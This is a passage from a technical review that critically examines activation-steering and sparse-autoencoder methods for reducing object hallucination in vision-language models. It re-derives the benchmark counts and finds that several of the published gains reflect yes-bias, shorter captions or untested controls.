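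Shorter token limits give somewhat better evidence, because most captions are likely to reach the limit with or without steering. At 64 tokens, REVIS lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CHAIR_S from 14% to 7% and its CHAIR_I from 6.4% to 3.4%. At 128 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 28% to 20% and CHAIR_I from 8.2% to 7.4%. So REVIS probably does more than shorten the text. Its lead over other methods is small at 64 tokens, though. ONLY, which edits one layer's attention heads to reduce language bias, had a CHAIR_S of 8%, which is one more caption with a hallucinated object than REVIS.

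### More "yes" answers on POPE

REVIS raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on all three versions of POPE. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in object hallucination, but the published accuracy and recall imply otherwise. Assuming 1,500 questions of each kind, as in the standard benchmark, the counts are:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Objects missed | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.3 → 91.9 | 304 → 204 | 18 → 39 |
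| Popular | 88.2 → 90.3 | 304 → 204 | 49 → 87 |
| Adversarial | 87.1 → 87.8 | 302 → 204 | 85 → 162 |

On the adversarial version, the unsteered model's recall of 79.87% means it found 1,198 of the 1,500 objects that were present. Its accuracy of 87.10% means it gave 2,613 correct answers in total, so 1,415 were correct "no" answers, which leaves 85 false "yes" answers. With REVIS, the same calculation gives 1,296 objects found and 162 false "yes" answers.

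False "yes" answers, which are the object hallucinations, roughly doubled in every version. Accuracy rose because the model missed about a hundred fewer objects. Finding more objects is useful, but REVIS is meant to reduce hallucinations.

A general shift towards "yes" would be enough to explain these gains. Under the threshold model of yes/no decisions applied to Nullu above, unsteered Qwen2.5-VL could have reached about 94% on the random version, 91% on the popular one and 89% on the adversarial one just by answering "yes" more readily. REVIS scores lower than this on all three. The threshold model is a simplification, but there is no evidence in this comparison that REVIS made Qwen2.5-VL better at telling present objects from absent ones.

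LLaVA-1.5 moved in the same direction. On the adversarial questions, its missed objects fell from 327 to 252 and its false "yes" answers rose from about 177 to 243, while accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Qwen3-VL's answers hardly changed. InternVL3.5 moved in the opposite direction. On average, its false "yes" answers fell from about 244 to 179 per version, and its missed objects rose from about 112 to 157. Its accuracy also rose slightly, making this the paper's clearest case of REVIS reducing object hallucination on POPE.

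A vector can increase "yes" answers on POPE and still reduce errors in captions. POPE questions take a one-word answer, and a vector that represents the presence of visual content may favour "yes" over "no". In a caption, the same vector may favour words for prominent objects over words for doubtful ones. However, the two results do not confirm each other, and for Qwen2.5-VL only the caption result suggests less hallucination.

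### How much strength, layer and threshold matter

Wu and colleagues tested six steering strengths on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The POPE figures are averages over the three versions.

| Strength | CHAIR_S (%) | POPE recall (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31 | 79.8 | 70.2 |
| 1.0 | 27 | 84.3 | 73.1 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 84.9 | 72.1 |
| 1.4 | 29 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
| 1.6 | 25 | 86.4 | 72.2 |
| 1.8 | 30 | 87.3 | 69.5 |
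| 2.0 | 29 | 87.4 | 70.0 |

The hallucination rate goes up and down as the strength increases, from 26% to 29% to 25% to 30%, which is what one would expect from chance differences among 100 captions. The paper instead describes a smooth curve with its lowest point at a strength of 1.6. The published 25% is the lowest of the six results, and the paper doesn't mention a separate set of images for choosing the strength. The average over all six is 27.7%, so a fairer estimate of the effect may be three or four captions instead of six. POPE recall rises at every step, so the vector's most dependable effect on this model is to make it say "yes" more often.

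The layer matters more than the strength. At layers 23 to 26 of Qwen2.5-VL, REVIS lowered POPE recall below the unsteered 79.8%, to as little as 64.8% at layer 23, and CHAIR_S was between 29% and 37%. At layer 27, it raised recall to 86.4%. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that visual information is still entangled with language at the earlier layers. But they used a strength of 1.6 at every layer, and each layer's vector has its own length, so the edit may have been too strong at some layers and too weak at others.

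In LLaVA-NeXT, steering at four other layers did not change the POPE averages from those of the unsteered model. Either the gate stayed closed on those questions or the edits were too weak to change the scores. CHAIR_S was 27% at three of these layers and 26% at the chosen one, a difference of one caption. LLaVA-1.5 was far more sensitive to the choice of layer. Steering one layer later than the chosen one gave a CHAIR_S of 51% and an MM-Vet score of 12.3, and steering three layers earlier made the model repeat itself endlessly.

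Removing the threshold had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-VL. REVIS then edited every token, yet CHAIR_S stayed at 25% and average POPE accuracy at 90.0%. The paper doesn't report how often the threshold triggers an edit, so we can't tell whether REVIS was already editing most tokens or whether editing the low-risk tokens made no difference. For this model, the one in the main table, the evidence doesn't support the claim that REVIS works by intervening only where needed.

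The LLaVA models do need the threshold. Without it, steering made LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIR_S worse, raising it from 30% to 34%. With it, the score fell to 26%. LLaVA-1.5 without the threshold began a normal description of the ribbon-cutting ceremony and then repeated the word "until" endlessly. With the threshold it finished the description, but mentioned three times that people were wearing ties.

### General ability and speed

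Wu and colleagues also reran VTI, which adds vectors at every layer, and found that it badly damaged Qwen2.5-VL. The model's MM-Vet score fell from 70.18 to 56.38, with the largest losses in writing, knowledge and recognition, and its MME total fell from 2,328 to 2,084. VTI reduced hallucination from 14% to 9% at 64 tokens, so a paper that reported only that result would have missed the drop in the other scores. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VTI, because the REVIS paper doesn't list the steering strengths it used for VTI, and VTI's developers used much weaker steering for captions than for other tasks.

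With REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score rose from 70.18 to 72.16 and its MME total from 2,328 to 2,345. The MM-Vet gain is small compared with the differences between steering strengths in the table above, so it is safest to conclude only that REVIS did not reduce performance. The 32-billion-parameter version's score also barely changed, from 74.3 to 74.1.

REVIS lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 35.92 to 33.53. Wu and colleagues call this score stable, and it did not change much more than Qwen2.5-VL's did. The component scores changed more: LLaVA-1.5 improved at spatial questions (26.9 to 34.7) and at reading text (25.4 to 29.8), but its recognition score fell from 41.9 to 36.1. Recognition includes identifying what an image shows, so this drop is a concern for a method meant to restore visual information. VTI scored 32.94 on the same test, 0.6 points below REVIS. The gap was much wider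 on MME, where REVIS raised LLaVA-1.5's total from 1,754 to 1,787 and VTI lowered it to 1,507.

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, average accuracy rose by about one percentage point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its 32-billion-parameter version and Qwen3-VL, and stayed the same for LLaVA-NeXT. Every published score is a multiple of half a point, which would fit 200 questions in each of the three question formats. If so, a one-point gain is about six questions out of 600. These results suggest that REVIS doesn't harm general ability, but they don't show that it improves reasoning.

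REVIS took about 25 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, because it only computes a cosine and sometimes adds a vector at one layer. Visual contrastive decoding and M3ID took about 50 milliseconds because they run the model twice for each token. Neither did better than the unsteered model on Qwen2.5-VL's captions at 512 tokens, where their CHAIR_S scores were 34% and 31%, respectively. M3ID's extra computation also left its scores on the short answers of POPE and MME identical to the unsteered model's.

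### Does the purification help?

The main argument for the projection is that it allows strong steering without ruining the output. When Wu and colleagues steered with the raw visual vector, results got worse above a strength of 0.5, and at about 0.7 the model produced empty or endlessly repeated text. CHAIR fell to zero at that point because the output mentioned no objects at all, including absent ones. The purified vector worked at strengths up to 2.0.

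But the same strength doesn't produce equally large edits with both vectors, because the projection shortens the purified vector and the published formula doesn't restore its length. If the cosine between the raw and prior vectors were 0.94, the purified vector would be about a third as long as the raw one, and a strength of 2.0 would produce an edit about as long as the raw vector does at 0.7. Smaller edits could then account for all of the greater stability. If the cosine were 0.5, the purified edit at 2.0 would be about two and a half times as long as the raw one at 0.7, and smaller edits couldn't explain the stability. The paper doesn't report the cosine, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

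LLaVA-1.5 provides evidence against the language prior being the only cause of the collapse. The model repeated "until" endlessly when steered with the purified vector at a strength of 1.1, the value Wu and colleagues chose for it. The gate, rather than the projection, prevented the collapse in this model.

Wu and colleagues also increased the strength for LLaVA-1.5 while it described a photograph of a girl playing tennis. At 1.1, the caption gained details such as a yellow racquet and a white shirt. At 1.5, the entire output was "image.jpg)". They suggest that the vector may encode the abstract concept of an image. That fits how they built it, by averaging the difference between having an image and not having one, but fits less well with the claim that the vector restores the suppressed details of a particular photograph. A single example isn't enough to tell which is right.

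Making two vectors perpendicular does not separate their meanings. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* about their own method, which also splits hidden states into perpendicular parts. They therefore train the direction used for the split. Two classifiers predict whether the model's answer was correct, one from the part along the direction and the other from the remainder. Training adjusts the direction to help the first classifier and hinder the second, but Cheng and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee a remainder free of such information. REVIS has no comparable check. It removes one averaged direction, and any part of the language prior that lies in other directions stays in the vector.

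A direction that describes a change in the hidden states more accurately may not steer better. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Prior Directions*, in an experiment with four LVLMs. They showed each model a screenshot and asked where an item was, while a sentence in the prompt named an outdated location. For 500 examples per model, they recorded how this sentence changed the hidden states compared with an irrelevant sentence, and used singular value decomposition to find the 16 main directions of change. They then shuffled the pairs, so that each state with the misleading sentence was compared with a state from a different screenshot, and repeated the procedure.

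The directions from correct pairs described new examples better, capturing 37% to 55% of the squared length of the changes, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 45% for the directions from shuffled pairs. But when Gong and colleagues used the directions to undo part of the change in 66 cases where the misleading sentence had caused an error, those from correct pairs restored the right answer in 60 cases and those from shuffled pairs in 59. A random edit of the same length restored it in seven.

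To understand why the shuffled directions worked so well, the researchers split each shuffled edit into a part within the space spanned by the correct directions and a part perpendicular to it, then scaled both to the same length. The first part restored 59 answers and the second restored 20. These edits used the hidden state from a run without the misleading sentence, so they are useful for diagnosis but not in ordinary use. The errors were also about locations on a screen, whereas REVIS deals with absent objects.

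Researchers could test REVIS directly with the same kind of comparison, adding the raw vector, the purified vector and several random vectors at the same layer while editing the same tokens and scaling all edits to the same length. The published ablations vary the strength, the layer and the threshold, but they always use the purified vector. They show that REVIS as a whole can reduce the number of faulty captions, most convincingly in LLaVA-1.5, but not how much of that reduction comes from subtracting the language prior.

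## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A steering vector built from averages contains everything that differs between the two sets of examples. REVIS subtracts one known direction from this vector, but the other differences remain. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split hidden states into many small parts, called features. A researcher can then pick one feature, look at the images and words that activate it, and add or subtract only that feature.

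### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$. The decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the state:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each $d_i$, the decoder direction of feature $i$, is a fixed vector with as many entries as the hidden state. One published SAE for LLaVA-NeXT represents hidden states of 4,096 numbers using 131,072 features, at most 256 of which are active at once.

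Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero coefficients. With TopK, the cap of $k$ active features can do the work of the second term. Training uses no labels, so the features come without names, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than its states have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If this is true, a single entry of the state, or a direction computed by averaging states, mixes many concepts. An SAE feature is active on only a few inputs. If those inputs are all pictures of dogs, "dog" is a reasonable name for the feature.

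Suppose a state has two entries, (5.1, 3.8), and the encoder finds two active features: "dog", with direction (1, 0) and coefficient 2, and "bench", with direction (0.6, 0.8) and coefficient 5. With no bias, the decoder gives (5, 4), so the reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.2). Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the state weakens "bench" by 3 and leaves (3.3, 1.4). Lowering the coefficient from 5 to 2 and decoding gives (3.2, 1.6) instead, because decoding drops the error. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds the error back after decoding, which restores (3.3, 1.4). In a real model, the error contains everything that the dictionary failed to capture.

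Subtracting a feature's direction also changes states in which the feature is inactive. If "bench" starts at 0, subtracting 3 units pushes it to −3, a value the SAE never used to describe a state because ReLU outputs can't be negative.

### SSL: one feature for the image and one for the text

Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, applied the LLaVA-NeXT autoencoder to object hallucination and called their method SSL. The model captioned 4,000 COCO images, and they recorded its layer-25 state at object words, leaving out words that the model splits into several tokens. They took equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects from each image, 1,784 states in all. For each feature $j$ they then computed

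$$s_j = f_j^{\text{hall}} - f_j^{\text{faithful}},$$

the share of hallucinated objects on which the feature was active minus the share of real ones. The feature with the highest score became the "hallucination" feature and the one with the lowest score the "faithful" feature.

On held-out states, a simple classifier was right 66.7% of the time using the hallucination feature, 69.5% using the faithful feature, and 73.0% using both. Randomly chosen features stayed near 50%, but that control is weak because so few of the 131,072 features are active at once that a random one will nearly always be zero and can't classify anything. Balancing the sample within each image rules out differences between images as an explanation, but hallucinated objects still tend to come later in the caption, so the features might partly track position.

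SSL adds the faithful direction to the image tokens and subtracts the hallucination direction from the tokens of the answer, both at one layer. The strength depends on the length of the state:

$$h' = h \pm \gamma\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}\,d.$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, the edit is 80% as long as the state itself. If the direction is perpendicular to the state, this turns the state by about 39 degrees. The table gives CHAIR in percent, averaged over five runs on 500 images:

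| Model | Layer | $\gamma$ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 16 | 0.6 | 29.6 → 25.2 | 8.0 → 6.5 | 166 → 163 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 | 0.8 | 49.4 → 41.1 | 14.2 → 12.0 | 83 → 82 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8 | 0.2 | 45.4 → 38.5 | 13.1 → 11.5 | 92 → 103 |

The captions did not get much shorter, though the paper doesn't report recall. SSL did less well on the other tests. POPE F1 rose by about half a point for the two LLaVA models and fell slightly for InstructBLIP. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 varied questions, GPT-4o graded the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's answers at 4.7 out of 10 with SSL, down from 5.3 without it, although this model had the largest drop in CHAIR_S. LLaVA-NeXT's grade for detail fell from 6.0 to 5.3.

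CHAIR can be misleading when steering is stronger. At $\gamma = 0.6$, InstructBLIP's CHAIR_S was only 0.8%, and its average output length grew to 350. About four of the 500 captions mentioned an absent object, yet absent objects made up 22% of all object mentions. If each of those captions mentioned one absent object, all 500 captions together contained fewer than 20 object mentions.

Hua and colleagues present the results on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP as evidence that the two directions carry over to other models. The vectors have the same number of entries as these models' states, but nothing in training gave those entries the same meaning across different language models. Even in LLaVA-NeXT, SSL applies directions from layer 25 at layer 16. Reversing the signs increased hallucination in all three models, so general disturbance can't be the whole explanation. But any vector with a small,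 steady effect on hallucination should have the opposite effect when reversed. Hua and colleagues also chose the layer and strength for each model after scanning its layers, and such a search could find a setting where even an unrelated vector reduces hallucination. They tested random features only as classifiers and did not steer with them.

### SAVE: features from yes/no questions

Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, did run that control. They asked the model 10,000 questions about whether an object was in an image, half about objects that were there and half about plausible but absent objects that GPT-3.5 had suggested. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active for correct answers than for wrong ones. They call the highest-scoring feature the "visual understanding" feature and the lowest-scoring one the "hallucinated" feature. The first separated correct from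 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93, and the second with an AUROC of 0.82.

As with REVIS, the wrong answers include missed objects as well as invented ones. A feature may also score well because it signals confidence rather than anything visual, since models are usually right more often when they are confident. *Dr. No* (2026) gives some support for this concern, because it steers vision-language models with SAE features associated with committing to an answer or abstaining.

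SAVE edits the tokens of the input and leaves the generated ones alone. Park and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, calling the one built on the language model Mistral "LLaVA-1.6", and a Qwen2-VL model. All scores are in percent:

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2 → 21.4 | 7.9 → 5.4 | 41 → 36 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2 → 28.0 | 9.0 → 7.0 | 45 → 29 |
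| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 → 20.2 | 7.2 → 5.9 | 32 → 23 |

The main gain of about 10 points is for LLaVA-1.6, with steering at layer 24 and a strength of 15. The control is convincing here because steering with five random features, one at a time, gave an average CHAIR_S of 31.0%, almost the same as no steering, while adding the hallucinated feature raised it to 38.0%. CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I also fell by the same proportion, so there is no sign that the captions mention fewer objects. Separately trained SAEs at layers 8 and 12 lowered CHAIR_S to 23.8% and 21.6%, so the result is less likely to come from a lucky choice of feature at one layer.

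Other ablations are harder to reconcile with the name "visual understanding". Steering with the top three features together gave 30.2%, and the top five gave 30.6%, which removes nearly all of the gain. Adding the features with the next-highest scores should not have this effect if they also represented visual understanding, though the larger combined edit may be part of the reason. Subtracting the hallucinated feature alone gave 29.8%. Results also varied with steering strength. At layer 24, a strength of 5 gave 32.2%, slightly worse than no steering, and 10 gave 29.4%. The reported 21.4% is the lowest of nine usable settings, and the paper does not mention using separate images to choose among them. Three more settings produced corrupted captions, such as repeated blanks.

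### What SAVE changes in Qwen2-VL

For LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, Park and colleagues used a different edit: they set the chosen feature's coefficient to the steering strength, decoded, and replaced the hidden state with the result. Their formula does not add the reconstruction error back, so the model loses whatever the SAE can't represent, apart from any effect of the chosen feature.

In Qwen2-VL, this loss could explain most of the improvement. At layer 24, strengths of 5, 10 and 15 gave CHAIR_S values of 20.8%, 21.0% and 21.4%. At layer 20, the same strengths gave 23.8%, 23.6% and 24.4%. If the feature had halved hallucination, tripling its strength should have changed the result more. All of these runs use reconstructed states, and there is no baseline that runs the same model on reconstructed states without changing a coefficient.

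One MMHal-Bench result counts against this explanation for LLaVA-NeXT. Steering with random features gave a hallucination rate of 43%, compared with 45% without steering and 29% with SAVE. The paper's text attributes this test to LLaVA-1.6, but the scores match those of LLaVA-NeXT. If the scores are LLaVA-NeXT's, decoding alone did little to reduce its hallucination rate on this benchmark.

Qwen2-VL's CHAIR_S fell by half but its CHAIR_I by only 18%. This mismatch, similar to the one in REVIS's results, could mean that its captions also mention up to about 38% fewer objects. The paper doesn't report recall or caption length for this model, but its efficiency test on LLaVA-NeXT lists 174 generated tokens with SAVE and 215 without.

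The POPE scores raise a further problem. On Qwen2-VL, they imply the following counts, out of 1,500 questions of each kind:

| Version | Objects missed | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 229 → 144 | 112 → 188 |
| Adversarial | 229 → 145 | 170 → 300 |

SAVE made Qwen2-VL more likely to answer "yes", as VTI did with Qwen-VL and REVIS did with Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 86.7% to 85.2%.

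Park and colleagues argue from results on LLaVA-NeXT that SAVE has no such bias. Steering corrected an average of 37 wrong "yes" answers and 41 wrong "no" answers per version of POPE. These counts leave out correct answers that became wrong. In the main results, steering reduced the total number of errors by only three or four per version, so if both tests used the same settings, it introduced almost as many errors as it removed.

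With steering, LLaVA-1.6's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, rose from 42.2 to 43.7. Its scores improved for reading text and answering spatial questions but fell for recognition, knowledge and writing. However, this test used layer 20 and a strength of 3, a much milder edit than the one that lowered CHAIR_S by 10 points, so the result doesn't show how the stronger edit affects general ability.

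### Contrastive Neuron Steering: features of the vision encoder

SSL and SAVE choose their features once and apply them whatever the question, as *NeuronEye* (2026) points out. In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead derive the edit from each image. Their SAE decomposes the vision encoder's output before the language model receives it. It has about 65,000 features, which they call neurons, and at most 20 are active at once. It is a Matryoshka SAE, meaning that smaller subsets of its features also learn to reconstruct the input on their own.

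Ten features were among the 20 strongest for every image. These always-on features responded to textures and colours. The others were more specific and included features for corn, oranges and dogs wearing Christmas hats. Lyu and colleagues set different groups of features to zero and tested LLaVA-1.5 on the random version of POPE. Removing the always-on features left accuracy at about 84.7%, but removing the image-specific ones cut it to 63.1%.

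They conclude that image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination. However, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that about 87% of the additional errors were missed objects. Removing a model's most informative visual features makes it worse at recognizing what is in the image, which is little evidence about why an intact model hallucinates. Zeroing random features outside the top 20 had little effect, but many of those would have been inactive anyway.

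Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS) encodes the clean image $v$ and a noisy copy $v'$, and changes the coefficients to

$$\tilde z = z(v) + \lambda\,\big(z(v) - z(v')\big),$$

leaving the always-on features as they were. At the recommended $\lambda = 1$, a feature with a coefficient of 3 in the clean image and 1 in the noisy one rises to 5, and a feature that appears only in the noisy copy, at 2, becomes −2. This is contrastive decoding moved from word probabilities to image features. It needs one more pass through the vision encoder, but not through the language model, so captions took 14% longer instead of about twice as long.

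With captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 55.1% to 51.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 57.4% to 52.2% for InstructBLIP, from 52.1% to 48.7% for Qwen-VL and from 30.2% to 29.2% for LLaVA-NeXT. These gains are small, but they don't seem to come from describing less, since LLaVA-1.5's Hal on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 34.7% while its Cover rose from 51.0% to 52.4%. Average POPE accuracy rose from 80.6% to 83.9%. These experiments used sampling, and in the VISTA tests, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised accuracy by about as much without steering.

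The autoencoder may not be necessary for this. Because the decoder is linear, decoding $\tilde z$ gives

$$\hat h(v) + \lambda\,\big(\hat h(v) - \hat h(v')\big),$$

apart from the special treatment of the always-on features. One could compute the same contrast from the encoder's ordinary output without any SAE. Only the always-on rule depends on the features, and dropping it raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 51.2% to 52.4%. CNS also moves in the opposite direction to VTI. It pushes features away from those of a disturbed image, while VTI's visual direction points from the original towards masked copies. Masking differs from noise, and VTI uses the same direction for all images, but the two explanations for why the edits work are difficult to combine.

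### Do the features mean what their names suggest?

The best evidence that the features are meaningful comes from single interventions by Lyu and colleagues. LLaVA-1.5 described a fork on a dining table that had none and answered "yes" when asked about it. Suppressing a fork feature changed the answer to "no". The same method corrected the model when it reported an absent tennis ball, and when it reported a dog in an image of a partly hidden sheep. The model also called a black apple red because a feature for strawberries was strongly active, and suppressing that feature corrected the colour.

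These are selected examples, and the researchers knew the right answer before choosing a feature. Suppressing a "shirt" feature also kept the word "shirt" out of a description, so the edit removes a concept whether or not it belongs there. CNS doesn't solve this, because if a false fork feature is active in the clean image and fades in the noisy one, the formula strengthens it.

The features in SSL and SAVE have much broader names, with weaker evidence behind them. Park and colleagues show that the images and patches that most activate the visual understanding feature are often of objects, while the hallucinated feature responds more to backgrounds. But a feature's effect when added to a state can differ from what activates it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a clear case in a text-only Qwen3 model. One feature was most active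 where the model said that, as an AI, it had no human experiences, so the standard method would label it "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at the highest strength there were none, and at half that strength the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher.

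They also found that suppressing any one of three features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced their contents with placeholder words. Random edits that changed the states by the same amount almost never did this. A similar combined effect could explain SAVE's failure with three and five features, though nobody has tested this.

The usual checks may miss such damage. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the variety of words fell to a third of normal, but tests for loops and abnormal length found no degenerate output. The only such check that SSL reports is average caption length, which would not reveal this drop in variety either.

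### Plain vectors and the cost of training

Park and colleagues compared SAVE with VTI and VISTA on LLaVA-1.6, where CHAIR_S was 21.4% for SAVE, 29.4% for VTI and 26.8% for VISTA. But VTI and VISTA use different examples and steer at many layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. A direct test would use SAVE's own 10,000 questions, subtract the average state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, and add the difference at layer 24, scaled to the length of SAVE's steering vector. None of the three papers reports such a test.

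In text-only models, SAE features have done worse than a plain difference of averages. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found this both for detecting concepts and for steering Gemma-2 models to write about them. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute how general this result is. When they chose and labelled features using data with known topics and tuned the strength for each feature, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that updates only a small number of weights, though it still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Their result is more relevant to SSL and SAVE, which also choose features with labelled data. It shows that choosing features carefully matters, but it does not show that an SAE beats an average made from the same labels.

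Steering with SAE features also requires a trained SAE. Hua and colleagues call SSL training-free in the sense that the LVLM's weights never change, and they downloaded an SAE that others had trained. It was the only fully open multimodal SAE they knew of, so they also used its directions at other layers and in other models. Park and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an SAE works meaningfully only at the layer it was trained on, and they trained one for each of five layers in both LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL. Training for LLaVA-1.6 used about 1.2 million image-caption pairs and 1.5 billion tokens. Lyu and colleagues trained their SAE for 100,000 steps on ImageNet, though other LVLMs with the same vision encoder can reuse it. ASD's averaged vector needed captions of only 100 images.

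## Choosing heads, tokens and vectors for each input

A fixed steering vector applies the same edit to every image, question and word. For example, "bench" gets the same edit as the "a" before it, and a question about colour gets the same edit as a question about whether there is a dog. If most words need no correction, steering strongly enough to suppress a false object may damage the rest of the caption. REVIS's threshold gate restricts the edit to some tokens, but those tokens all get the same edit. Other methods choose which attention heads to edit, which vector to add, or how strongly to steer at each word.

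### ICT: choosing attention heads

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ICT*, looked for the heads that respond most clearly to the image. They took 1,500 POPE questions whose answer is "yes", changed each question to "What is it in the image?" and added the object's name as the answer. The model then processed this text with the original image and with a noisy copy. For each head $n$, the image-level vector is the average difference in the head's output $o_n$ at the last token:

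$$s_n = \operatorname{mean}\left(o_n(\text{clean}) - o_n(\text{noisy})\right).$$

For the object-level vector, an object detector located the named object, and the researchers added noise only there.

To select heads, they trained a small classifier on each head's outputs to tell clean images from noisy ones, and kept the $K$ heads whose classifiers were most accurate on held-out examples. The best heads for the image-level contrast were mostly in early layers, such as 4 and 10, and those for the object-level contrast in later ones, such as 20 and 22. ICT adds the vectors to the outputs of the selected heads while the model writes. With only the image-level vectors, a layer's attention update becomes

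$$a' = \sum_n W_n\,(o_n + \alpha\, m_n s_n) = a + \alpha \sum_n m_n W_n s_n,$$

where $m_n$ is 1 for selected heads and 0 for the others, and $W_n$ is the matrix that converts a head's output to the length of the hidden state. The last term doesn't depend on the image or the text. Choosing heads therefore determines which vector each layer receives, but ICT is still a form of fixed-vector steering.

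ICT raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 81.4% to 87.4% on COCO images and from 79.0% to 85.3% on GQA images. However, the unsteered model used sampling, while the steered one used greedy decoding. In the VISTA tests, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 3.5 points without steering, so the switch could account for more than half of the gain on COCO. It probably doesn't explain the gain on GQA, where unsteered LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding reached only 76.6% in the ASD paper's tests.

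The COCO scores also suggest that Chen and colleagues tuned ICT separately for each version of POPE. Since the versions share their "yes" questions, a model with greedy decoding and fixed settings should have the same recall on each. ICT's published scores imply a recall of about 89% on the random version, 88% on the popular version and 80% on the adversarial version. The researchers searched 16 combinations of strength and number of heads and don't mention using a separate set of questions for the search.

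The two kinds of vector seem to have much the same effect. On adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.7% with the image-level vectors, 81.9% with the object-level vectors and 81.5% with both. Using both should have helped more than using either alone if one set restored the general scene and the other restored the details of objects.

### Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering: choosing a vector by question

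Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, also edit attention heads, but they let one of the vectors depend on the question. Their method, DMAS, works as follows:

1. Sort questions from AMBER and SEED, a multiple-choice benchmark, into four clusters by meaning.
2. Run the model on each question with a correct answer and again with a wrong one. For each cluster, average the differences in the heads' outputs at the last token. This gives four truthfulness vectors.
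3. Build a single visual perception vector by comparing clean images, paired with a sentence that lists objects in the image, with noisy images, paired with a sentence that lists absent objects.
4. For a new question, find the cluster whose questions are closest in meaning, as measured by the cosine between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text).
5. Add that cluster's truthfulness vector and the visual perception vector, each to the $K$ heads where its differences were largest.

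In LLaVA-1.5, the largest truthfulness differences were in layer 30 and the largest visual differences in layer 31. Yin and colleagues conclude that truthfulness and visual perception mostly involve different heads. However, ranking heads by the size of the difference favours layers with large outputs. ICT also compared clean and noisy images in LLaVA-1.5, but ranked heads by classifier accuracy and found its best image-level heads in layers 4 and 10. The selection rule therefore strongly affects which layers appear to contain "visual" heads.

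The evidence for using several truthfulness vectors is a t-SNE plot in which the four clusters occupy separate regions. Different topics may need different corrections, but the clusters could also be separate because their answers differ in form. The last token is part of the answer, which is "yes" or "no" in AMBER and one of several options in SEED. A cluster full of AMBER's existence questions, whose answer is always "no", would give a vector that points from "yes" to "no" whatever the image shows.

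The headline results for DMAS need some correction. LLaVA-1.5's total on the four MME-Hall subtasks rose by 94.66 points, from 565.33 to 659.99. But the unsteered model scored 604.99 in the paper's own test with greedy decoding, which DMAS uses, so steering accounts for 55 points. The 20.2% reduction in hallucinations that the paper claims on CHAIR is a drop of 20.2 percentage points in CHAIR_S, from 51.0% to 30.8%, or about 40% in relative terms. CHAIR_I fell by only 25%, from 15.2% to 11.4%, so the captions may also mention up to a fifth fewer objects. The paper reports neither recall nor caption length for this test.

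The CHAIR result can't come from adapting to the input. DMAS chooses its truthfulness vector using only the text of the question, and a CHAIR test gives every image the same prompt, so all 500 images get the same vector. Used alone, this vector lowered CHAIR_S to 34.2%, and the visual perception vector alone lowered it to 42.4%.

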